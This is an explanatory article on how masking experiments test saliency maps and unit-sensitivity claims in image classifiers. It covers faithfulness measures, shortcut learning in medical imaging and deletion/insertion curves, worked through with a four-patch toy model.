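# Testing feature-attribution and unit-sensitivity claims in vision networks by masking

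## What masking tests are for

In a masking test, an experimenter covers part of an image, or switches off part of a trained image classifier, and measures how much the prediction changes. Researchers usually do this to check an explanation. Several methods are meant to identify the region of a photograph that led a network to label it "dog", or the internal components that respond to colour, but all of them return a result whether or not it is right. If the identified part did matter, removing it should change the output more than removing another part of the same size.

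### From pixels to class scores

An image enters a classifier as a grid of numbers, normally three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a network whose first layer slides 96 small filters over the image, each 7 by 7 pixels. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the pixels match the filter's pattern. The network sets negative values to zero, shrinks the grids by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and passes the result to the next layer of filters. After five layers of filters, 256 channels of 6 by 6 numbers remain. The last layers combine these into one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

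Channels become more specialised with depth. Zeiler and Fergus found channels in the second layer that respond to corners and coloured edges, in the third to textures such as mesh, in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and in the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. A "unit" is either one such channel or a single neuron. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) interpret the class score as the amount of evidence for or against a class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

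### Where saliency maps come from

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Drawn over the image as a heat map, these numbers form a saliency map. Such a map amounts to a claim that the prediction depended more on the bright parts than on the dark ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, likewise treat heat maps as claims that can be stress-tested. Most saliency maps come from four families of methods.

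The cheapest maps show the gradient, which is how fast the class score changes as one nudges each pixel. Gradients mislead where a score has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the toy model $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$: raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lifts the output by 0.993, yet the gradient at $x=1$ is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ (all black, for instance) to the real image $x$:

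$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $i$ is one input value and $\alpha$ is the position along the line. The attributions add up to the whole change in score, $f(x)-f(x')$, but they depend on the choice of baseline.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network, typically at the last layer of filters. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. The result is a map a few cells across, which the software stretches to the size of the image.

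Occlusion and RISE need no gradients. Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how much the score falls at each position. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and gives a pixel a high value if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible. Both methods are built on masking, so a masking test favors them over the others.

Attention-based maps are used for transformers, networks that cut the image into patches and compute, in every layer, weights that set how much each patch draws on the others. Attention rollout multiplies these weights through the layers to trace the output back to the patches. However, the weights are an unreliable guide because, as Sarpong and Commey note, different attention patterns can produce nearly the same prediction.

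Attribution methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks, and according to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to a pixel and occlusion measures the effect of removing it. But a user with only one map can't tell what another method would have marked.

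### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) recounts that researchers have predicted tumour type in one benchmark of brain scans from information outside the tumour. A network trained on that benchmark to classify tumours could rely on that information and still produce a heat map that highlights the tumour, which a radiologist would find convincing.

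Such a map would be plausible without being faithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines faithfulness more strictly for saliency maps, requiring a map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Few maps will fully meet that standard. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to be unfaithful somewhere, because it simplifies the model, and they want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models and inputs.

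The problem extends beyond the brain scans. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists diagnostic networks that relied on surgeons' skin markings, chest drains, the left/right markers in X-rays, and cues too subtle for people to notice. A doctor looking at an attribution map has a fair chance of spotting a chest drain, but almost no chance of spotting the traces a particular scanner leaves in an image.

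A sensible-looking map also doesn't show that the prediction is sound. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) scored maps by how strongly they concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, then tested whether that score helped to catch errors. They used 303,768 decisions for each of two networks, from the training hospital and two outside sites. Adding the map score to an error detector that used the network's own confidence raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) For one network, the link between anatomically sensible maps and correct answers reversed between hospitals.

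In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to ignore features outside regions that experts had marked. The networks generalised better to shifted data, but the improvement did not track how far the attribution had moved towards those regions. Neither result measures faithfulness directly, but they weaken the case for trusting a map because it highlights the right region.

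### Why there is usually no answer key

A saliency map for an ordinary trained network can't be graded against the correct map, because nobody has one. As Samek and colleagues point out in their review, producing it would require an expert who already understood how the network decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness, because it measures plausibility.

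Researchers often use object outlines as an answer key for attribution maps, checking whether the brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, use handwritten digits to explain why this can fail. A 3 differs from an 8 partly in the blank space on its left, where an 8 has strokes. Their method gave high scores to blank pixels of that kind, and when they inverted the highest-scoring ones, the network's answer changed from 3 to 8. The map was right about what the network used, but it would have been counted as wrong if checked against the digit's outline.

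An intervention can measure how part of an image affects a network's score without a known correct explanation to compare against. The experimenter keeps the network fixed, changes one part of the image and runs both versions. Nothing else differs, so the change causes any difference in score. An attribution map alone does not establish such an effect. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, compute associations relative to some reference, and that interpreting them causally requires further assumptions. Some maps also hardly depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, still produced much the same map.

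*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) used masking to test networks trained to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, among them pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For all five conditions, networks trained on whole images did better on X-rays without the lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs. The researchers also trained new networks on images with the entire rectangle around the lungs removed, and these reached an AUC of at least 0.74 on pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray's projection reached 0.60. A radiology resident who examined 35 cases with the lungs or the rectangle removed found the condition in 2.

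Some of this has innocent explanations. Cutting along the lungs' outline also removes the heart and the tissue at the edges, and scores rose considerably when the whole rectangle around the lungs was visible. A masked X-ray also differs from the images the network trained on, which can itself disturb the output. Even so, a network that beats guessing with the whole rectangle removed is getting information from parts of the image where a radiologist would not look.

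### Two claims and one procedure

A second experiment by Sourget and colleagues, on retinal photographs, shows a limit of testing only which region a network uses. Their network's task was to detect glaucoma, and its heat map marked the optic disc, where a doctor would look. Doctors judge the disc's proportions, in particular how much of it the central cup takes up; its overall size is not a sign of the disease. But when the researchers enlarged the visible disc region for only one of the two diagnoses, a network trained on cut-out discs separated them perfectly (an AUC of 1.0) at the smallest enlargement tried. This does not establish what a network trained on whole photographs does, but such a network may have relied on the wrong property of the disc even though its heat map marked the right place.

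Masking tests therefore check two kinds of claim. The first is that a particular region of the image drove the network's prediction. The second is that a particular unit inside the network is sensitive to a property such as colour or blur. A sensitivity value is the share of the unit's variation that belongs to that property.

Within a single image, the region that most affects the classification can differ from the region that a unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and measured the probability of the correct class and the activity of the most strongly responding channel in the fifth layer. That channel responded to text on the car, but the class probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. A strong response inside the network is thus poor evidence that the final answer depends on it, since the later layers combine many channels.

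The procedure is much the same for both claims. The experimenter ranks the candidates by the values under test, masks the top of the ranking, measures the change in the output and compares it with what chance would give. For a saliency map, the candidates are pixels or patches, and the experimenter removes them step by step while tracking a target score, usually the logit or probability of one fixed class. For sensitivity values, the candidates are units, and the experimenter masks their activations. A mask whose position is decided by the values under test is called a guided mask.

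A fall in the score means little without a comparison with chance, because covering almost any part of an image lowers the score somewhat. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammography, tested whether a classifier used the lesion by filling it in from the surrounding tissue and measuring how far the score fell. The study then did the same to up to five random regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracted their average fall. Only a remainder above zero counts as reliance on the lesion. The same subtraction works for a heat map, with a random ranking in place of the random regions.

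### Early masking experiments

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the sliding grey square in a paper that circulated in 2013 and appeared at a conference in 2014. They wanted to know whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top answer became "tennis ball". They showed this for three pictures, which is more an illustration than a measurement. A smaller experiment in the same paper already included a comparison with randomly chosen parts. They covered the same facial part in five pictures of dogs and checked whether the fifth layer's output changed in a consistent direction, with lower scores meaning more consistency. Eyes and noses scored between 0.067 and 0.079, and random parts of the dog scored 0.107.

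In 2015 Bach and colleagues instead used masking to check a map they already had. The map came from their own method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. They tested it on handwritten digits, with white coded as −1 and black as 1, and flipped pixels by reversing their sign. The score for the true digit fell fast when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and much more slowly when they flipped pixels with scores near zero. They also flipped randomly chosen pixels for comparison. They acknowledged that digits suited their method and that photographs would be harder, because a grey box hides a flower well enough but not a grey road.

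Five of the same six researchers applied the test to photographs the same year. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015, published in a journal in 2017), Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the square that the map ranked highest. They replaced 100 squares, about 16% of the image, on 5,040 images from each of three collections, and compared every method with a random order. LRP performed best on all three, though the result would carry more weight if the team had not invented LRP. Plain gradient maps beat the random order on one collection of scenes, at least for the first squares, but did worse than random on another collection with the same classifier. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the second collection lying outside the classifier's training data, where they saw little reason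 for its gradients to be informative.

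## Stating the claim so that a mask can test it

The claim that a region was important to a prediction is too vague to test, because it can mean at least three things. The region may have been necessary, in which case the score should fall when it is masked. The region may have been sufficient, in which case the score should stay high when everything else is masked. Or the attributions may be meant as quantities, in which case removing a patch with the value 0.2 should lower the score by 0.2. An attribution map can pass one of these tests and fail the others, even on a very simple model.

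### Needed or enough

Suppose an image has four patches, A to D, each either visible (1) or masked (0), and a classifier computes this score for "dog":

$$s = 0.1 + 0.6\cdot\max(A,B) + 0.2\cdot C$$

A and B could be the dog's two ears, either of which is enough for the network to recognise an ear. C could be a collar, and D a piece of sky that has no effect. With everything visible, the score is 0.9.

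Removing A alone doesn't change the score, because B still supplies the 0.6. Removing C alone lowers the score by 0.2. By this test, only the collar appears to matter. But an image with only A visible scores 0.7, and one with only C visible scores 0.3, which suggests the ear matters far more than the collar.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave these two tests their usual names. Their benchmark is for text classifiers that mark a few words or sentences as the reason for an answer, but the definitions work just as well for image patches. For a marked set $R$ in an input $x$:

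$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

High comprehensiveness is good, since it means that the score fell when the marked part went. Sufficiency runs the other way, and a low value is good. In the four-patch model the two measures give:

| Marked set | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
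| A | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness ranks patch C above patch A, but sufficiency reverses that order. The conflict remains if the map may mark two patches, because removing A and B lowers the score more than removing any other pair, while keeping only A and C preserves the full score.

The zero for A is the more worrying result in practice, because photographs often contain redundant evidence. Comprehensiveness can't distinguish an ear from a piece of sky when the other ear provides the same evidence. Removing both ears at once would show that the network depends on them, but the experimenter has to think of trying it. Similarly, removing one unit inside a network may change little because another carries the same information.

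Both measures need a set of marked pixels, but a heat map gives every pixel a value, so someone has to choose a cut-off. In tests on text, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

### Accurate in size

A test that removes patches in order of rank ignores how far apart their values are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, give the example of two maps of the same three features, one with the values 1, 2 and 3 and the other with 1, 1.1 and 100. In the first map, the third feature is slightly more important than the second feature, while in the other map it is far more important. Both maps get the same result because the features are removed in the same order.

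Testing the sizes means comparing a predicted change with a measured one. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as the average squared gap between the two:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^\top\phi - \big(s(x) - s(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is the amount subtracted from each part of the image. The product $I^\top\phi$ is the drop in score that the attributions imply, and $s(x)-s(x-I)$ is the drop that actually occurs. A lower value is better, and zero means the two drops match for every change.

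The experimenter chooses which changes $I$ to try, and this choice can determine which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that several familiar methods each achieve the lowest possible infidelity under some choice. Occlusion, which computes its values by removing one pixel at a time, is best when the test does the same. The gradient is best when the test changes single pixels by tiny amounts, and Shapley values are best when it removes random groups of pixels with particular weights. (A Shapley value is what a feature adds to the score on average, over every order in which the features could appear. SHAP is a family of methods for approximating it.) An infidelity score therefore means little without a description of the changes used. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues recommend removing squares, because when scattered single pixels are removed, their neighbours still carry almost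 all of the same information.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, had earlier proposed a related requirement, Sensitivity-*n*. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the attributions add up to the drop from removing that set:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } S)$$

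No map of the four-patch model can satisfy this for every $n$, because one number per feature can't represent interactions between features. Removing A or B alone doesn't change the output, so with $n=1$ both must get 0, but removing both lowers it by 0.6, so with $n=2$ their values must add up to 0.6. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that five common methods, including occlusion and Integrated Gradients, satisfy Sensitivity-*n* for all $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

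They therefore measured how closely each method satisfies it. For each image, they removed 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the Pearson correlation between the summed attributions of the removed features and the drops in score. The four-patch model is small enough that we can test every set. Its occlusion map is (0, 0, 0.2, 0), and its Shapley map is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0) because A and B share the 0.6 equally.

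| Test | Occlusion map | Shapley map |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one patch removed at a time | 0 | 0.045 |
| Infidelity, all four removed at once | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correlation, $n=1$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Correlation, $n=2$ | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Correlation, $n=3$ | −0.33 | 0.94 |

Trained networks show the same pattern. In all of Ancona and colleagues' experiments, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as $n$ grew. On a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients gave high values to the blank middle of the digit and occlusion did not. Removing pixels in the order ranked by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing them in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients had changed it more. The researchers suggest that removing any one pixel from the blank middle has little effect because the others remain, but that removing many together has a large one. If so, those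 pixels resemble A and B.

### Why the measures disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the measures rank two explanations in opposite orders. They prove this for every pairing of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using a model with four features, one input and three explanations. The first explanation has the lowest infidelity (0, against 25.5 and 28), the second has the best sufficiency, and the third has the best comprehensiveness. The model is ordinary, and its score never falls when a feature is added.

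Their diagnosis is that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. It demands that an explanation describe the model accurately, but a heat map comes with no statement of what it describes. To complete the requirement, an evaluator has to specify:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one number.

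Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in the first choice. Comprehensiveness compares the image with a version that lacks the marked part, and sufficiency compares it with a version that has only the marked part. Infidelity also differs in the second choice, because a correct prediction of the drop scores well however small the drop is. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form. They leave out tests that retrain the model, which need more than a choice of inputs.

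They think the use of the explanation has to justify these choices, and they apply this idea to credit decisions. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting them by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet fixing either half of the combination would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either named reason. If the purpose is to help applicants improve or correct their records, that counts against the Shapley ranking. But ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when *either*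 of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one changes nothing, so this method assigns zero to both, as with A and B. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, so the context narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it.

The same reasoning applies to images. A developer needs a test of necessity to learn whether cropping out a watermark would change a network's answers, while a radiologist asking whether the lesion alone supports the diagnosis needs a test of sufficiency.

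Others draw a harsher conclusion from the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who found that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and a study of graph neural networks that questions whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal there at all. The four-patch model is evidence against treating every disagreement as a sign of unreliability. It has no noise, sampling or unfamiliar inputs, yet the measures still conflict because they quantify different things. But even a measure with a justified specification can give bad results, because masked photographs are unlike the training images. A separate study is needed to test whether a measure gives the same result when repeated.

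### What attributions cannot establish alone

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that two of the most popular mathematical properties of attribution methods, completeness and linearity, don't help with an important class of questions, so having them doesn't make masking unnecessary. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the whole change in score from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

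The questions are about what happens when one feature changes a little. Would raising it raise the score? Does the score respond to it at all? A user looks at the attribution and picks one of two answers. The theorem says that for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its output,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where both refer to the worst case over all the models that the user might be facing. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity the chance of not reporting one that is absent. A coin toss achieves equality, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

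A model with one feature shows why. Completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the outputs at the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$. If the model is flat around $x$ but much lower at $x'$, the feature gets a large attribution even though small changes to it don't affect the output. If the model is steep around $x$ but has the same output at $x'$, the feature gets zero. The attribution depends only on the outputs at these two points, which don't determine the slope at $x$. With more features, linearity allows the same construction for each one.

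The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with freely chosen linear pieces elsewhere. Networks with ordinary ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, meet the second condition once they are moderately large.

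The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which is that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it doesn't apply to plain gradients when the changes are small enough. (A separate result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), does have the broader form: with correlated features, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.) The theorem also doesn't cover a mask that replaces a feature with the same baseline the attribution method used, because the baseline then lies inside the range of changes. In a one-feature model, the attribution would equal the drop. With several features, the two can still differ, for a different reason. For example, the Shapley map gives A 0.3, but removing A alone causes no drop.

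Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst case over all possible models might not apply to the networks people train. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image datasets, and tested whether attributions showed if changing one feature by up to 10% of its range had an effect, and in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods did much better than chance on some of the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image experiments changed single pixels, which rarely have much effect, so they are weaker evidence about whole patches.

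The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to ask the model directly. To find out whether a feature affects the score, change it at random $n$ times and see whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is how far the feature may move and $L$ is the steepest slope the model can have. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five tries detect the effect 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, however, and for ten pixels that can vary together it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to exceed 90%. Nobody can search a whole photograph like this. Guided masks are a compromise, since they test only the regions that the map proposes.

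### Which output to follow

The claim also depends on the target score. Sarpong and Commey define attributions for a class's logit, DeYoung and colleagues track the class's probability, and Li and colleagues use accuracy over a whole dataset.

The same masking experiment can give different results in logits and in probabilities. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 8 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", which makes the probability of "dog" 0.9997. If masking one patch lowers the dog logit by 4, the probability falls only to 0.982. If masking a second patch as well lowers the logit by another 4, the probability falls to 0.5. The patches matter equally when measured by logit, but the second seems to matter 27 times as much when measured by probability. Masking them in the opposite order would make the first seem 27 times as important. A model that is additive in its logits can therefore fail Sensitivity-*n*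 in its probabilities.

Unlike a class's logit, its probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. If a mask raises the cat logit and leaves the dog logit unchanged, the probability of dog falls. Logits are therefore suited to testing claims about the evidence for one class, while probabilities are better for claims about why the network chose that class over the others.

Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes from right to wrong or back, so a large loss of confidence can leave it unchanged. It also describes a set of images rather than one prediction. Li and colleagues therefore use it only to judge which of two sets of features holds more information, and say that measuring how much more would need stronger assumptions.

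The experimenter must also choose which class's score to track. When the network is right, the predicted and true classes are the same. When it is wrong, tracking the predicted class tests an explanation of the error, while tracking the true class tests what evidence the network had for the right answer. Ancona and colleagues note that attribution studies usually use the true class, while Shanklin and colleagues use the predicted one. Either way, the class should stay fixed during the test. If masking changes the top prediction from "Pomeranian" at 0.90 to "tennis ball" at 0.85, an experimenter who tracks whichever class scores highest will record a drop of 0.05 and miss the change of answer.

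### A cheaper test for signed attributions

Attributions can be negative, and the meaning of the sign depends on the method. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose combined value in ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. An extra dollar in the second returns $10, against $1.05 in the first. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. Gradients are per-dollar attributions, which they call local. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients measure contributions relative to a baseline.

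Ordinary removal tests can count a correct local attribution as wrong. Suppose a dark pixel has a positive gradient, meaning that brightening it would raise the score. The test replaces the pixel with mid-grey, which brightens it, and the score rises. Because removal tests use a fall in score as the sign of an important pixel, the rise counts against the map even though the gradient was correct.

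Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, correct for this by taking the directions into account. If the change in score is written as a drop, as in the infidelity formula, each step of the removal test contributes

$$\operatorname{sign}(\phi_i)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(I_i)\cdot(\text{drop in score})$$

where $I_i$ is again the amount subtracted from the feature. The result is positive whenever the attribution had the right sign. For the dark pixel, $I_i$ and the drop are both negative, so the gradient gets credit.

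The experiments used skin-lesion images and loan records, with a linear model and a neural network for each and 4,744 settings of seven attribution methods. The linear models are the most useful check because their gradients are known to describe them correctly. The ordinary removal test scored the gradient hardly better than random values, while the directed version scored it well above the other methods.

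Infidelity can also test local attributions, but it relies on random samples. Iselborn and colleagues needed 640 samples per image for stable results, whereas the directed test is deterministic and needed 40 model evaluations. The directed test's median running time was 577 seconds, against 5,714 for infidelity. The two measures agreed moderately overall, with absolute rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.71. Across many LIME settings, however, their rankings were unrelated for one model and tended to be opposite for another. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to flaws in infidelity, partly because it gave its worst scores to nearly blank maps, which a user would at least recognise as useless. This argument is about which errors are more harmful and doesn't establish which measure was more accurate.

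The directed test is also weaker on images than on tables. The loan records have 20 features, and the test changes them one by one. Changing a 224 by 224 pixel lesion image in 20 steps alters about 2,500 pixels at a time, and the test adds up their attributions and score changes before taking the signs. Pixels that should push the score in opposite directions therefore share one sign.

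## Running a deletion and insertion test

Deletion and insertion tests work through the whole ranking, so they don't need the cut-off that a single measurement of comprehensiveness or sufficiency does. A deletion test masks the highest-ranked part of the image, then the next, until nothing is left, and records the target score after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order. At any point, the clean score minus the deletion curve is the comprehensiveness of the parts removed so far, and the clean score minus the insertion curve is the sufficiency of the parts restored so far.

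### The procedure

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the two tests their names and usual form. For each image, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the network on the unmasked image and fix the class to follow, usually the top prediction.
2. Compute the attribution map for that class and sort the pixels or patches from highest to lowest.
3. Choose how many of them to change at each step.
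4. For deletion, put the replacement value in the next group. For insertion, copy the next group back from the original image.
5. Run the network again and record the score of the fixed class. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the whole image has changed.
6. Compute the area under each curve.

The experimenter then averages the areas over all images. The ranking comes from the original image and stays fixed, because recomputing the map after every step would test a series of maps instead of one.

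Step 2 requires some decisions from the experimenter. A colour image usually has three attributions per pixel, which have to be combined, for instance by adding them. If the results can be negative, the experimenter can rank them from most positive to most negative or by absolute size. Ranking by absolute size removes strong evidence *against* the class early. That raises the score, which counts against the map even if the map was right about those pixels. Ranking from most positive to most negative removes such evidence last.

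A negative attribution doesn't always mean that a feature is evidence against the class. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a feature can raise a class's logit and still get a negative attribution for the class's probability, because it raises the logits of other classes more. The attributions and the target score should therefore refer to the same output.

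### From a curve to a number

For their 2015 experiments on photographs, Samek and colleagues defined the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(s(x^{(0)})-s(x^{(k)})\right)\right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, $L$ is the last step, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. AOPC is the average drop in score, and a higher value is better. The team filled the squares with random values, so they ran each test ten times.

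Petsiuk and colleagues use the area *under* the curve instead, with the fraction of changed pixels on the horizontal axis. With $n$ equal steps and scores $s_0$ to $s_n$, the trapezoid rule gives

$$\text{area}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{s_0+s_n}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}s_k\right)$$

A good map has a low deletion area, because the score falls early, and a high insertion area, because the score recovers early. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727 with a ResNet50 network, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

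A third summary compares two removal orders. MoRF ("most relevant first") is the ordinary deletion order, and LeRF ("least relevant first") is its reverse. If the map is good, the score should stay high through much of the LeRF removal. The area between the curves, $A_{\text{LeRF}}-A_{\text{MoRF}}$, is large if the map separates the parts that matter from the parts that don't. For a random ranking, the area is zero on average because reversing a random order gives another random order.

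If LeRF removal and insertion use the same replacement value, they produce the same images in reverse order, so the areas under their curves are equal. The areas differ in Petsiuk and colleagues' version, which replaces deleted pixels with a constant colour but inserts pixels into a blurred copy of the image.

The names of these tests can be misleading. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) reports one "deletion" score for which lower is better and another, computed by removing the least relevant pixels first, for which higher is better.

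### The four patches again

The model from the previous section is $s = 0.1 + 0.6\cdot\max(A,B) + 0.2\cdot C$, where A and B are the two ears and C is the collar. The fourth patch, D, is the sky. Suppose one map ranks the patches A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D.

| Patches changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, order A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
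| Deletion, order A, C, B, D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, order A, B, C, D | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, order A, C, B, D | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

For the first row, the trapezoid rule gives $\frac{1}{4}(0.5+0.9+0.3+0.1)=0.45$.

The first map does better on the deletion test, and the second does better on the insertion test. In deletion, the score collapses only when both ears are gone, so the best maps rank both ears at the top. In insertion, the second ear adds nothing once the first is visible, so it is better to rank the collar next. Each map's area on the test it wins is also the best possible, and no order of the four patches achieves both. The conflict therefore comes from the redundancy of A and B, and a better attribution method could not remove it.

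The area between the LeRF and MoRF curves is 0.25 for the first map and 0.20 for the second. The first map scores higher only because its advantage in deletion (0.10) is larger than its disadvantage in insertion (0.05).

### Normalising the scores

A network that gives an image a probability of 0.3 can lose at most 0.3, while one that gives it 0.95 can lose three times as much. Raw drops therefore depend on how confident the network was to begin with. A common correction rescales every score by the clean and fully masked scores of the same image:

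$$\tilde{s}_k=\frac{s_k-s_{\text{masked}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{masked}}}$$

Rescaling by the clean and fully masked scores makes every deletion curve start at 1 and end at 0. This can't change which of two maps scores better on a single image, but it can change which does better on average, because unconfident predictions now count as much as confident ones. Rescaling also amplifies noise when the clean and masked scores are close. If they are 0.30 and 0.25, the formula multiplies every fluctuation by 20. It is safer to exclude such images by a rule set in advance and report how many were excluded.

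Even after this correction, the best order of the four patches has a normalised deletion area of 0.44 rather than zero, because the network's answer doesn't change until the second ear is removed. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) therefore rescales scores between the lowest and highest attainable for the model and input. Deletion areas for the four patches range from 0.45 to 0.75, so on this scale the order A, B, C, D is perfect and A, C, B, D is a third of the way from best to worst. Finding the limits requires searching over the possible orders, which is easy for four patches (there are 24 orders) but has to be approximate for larger inputs.

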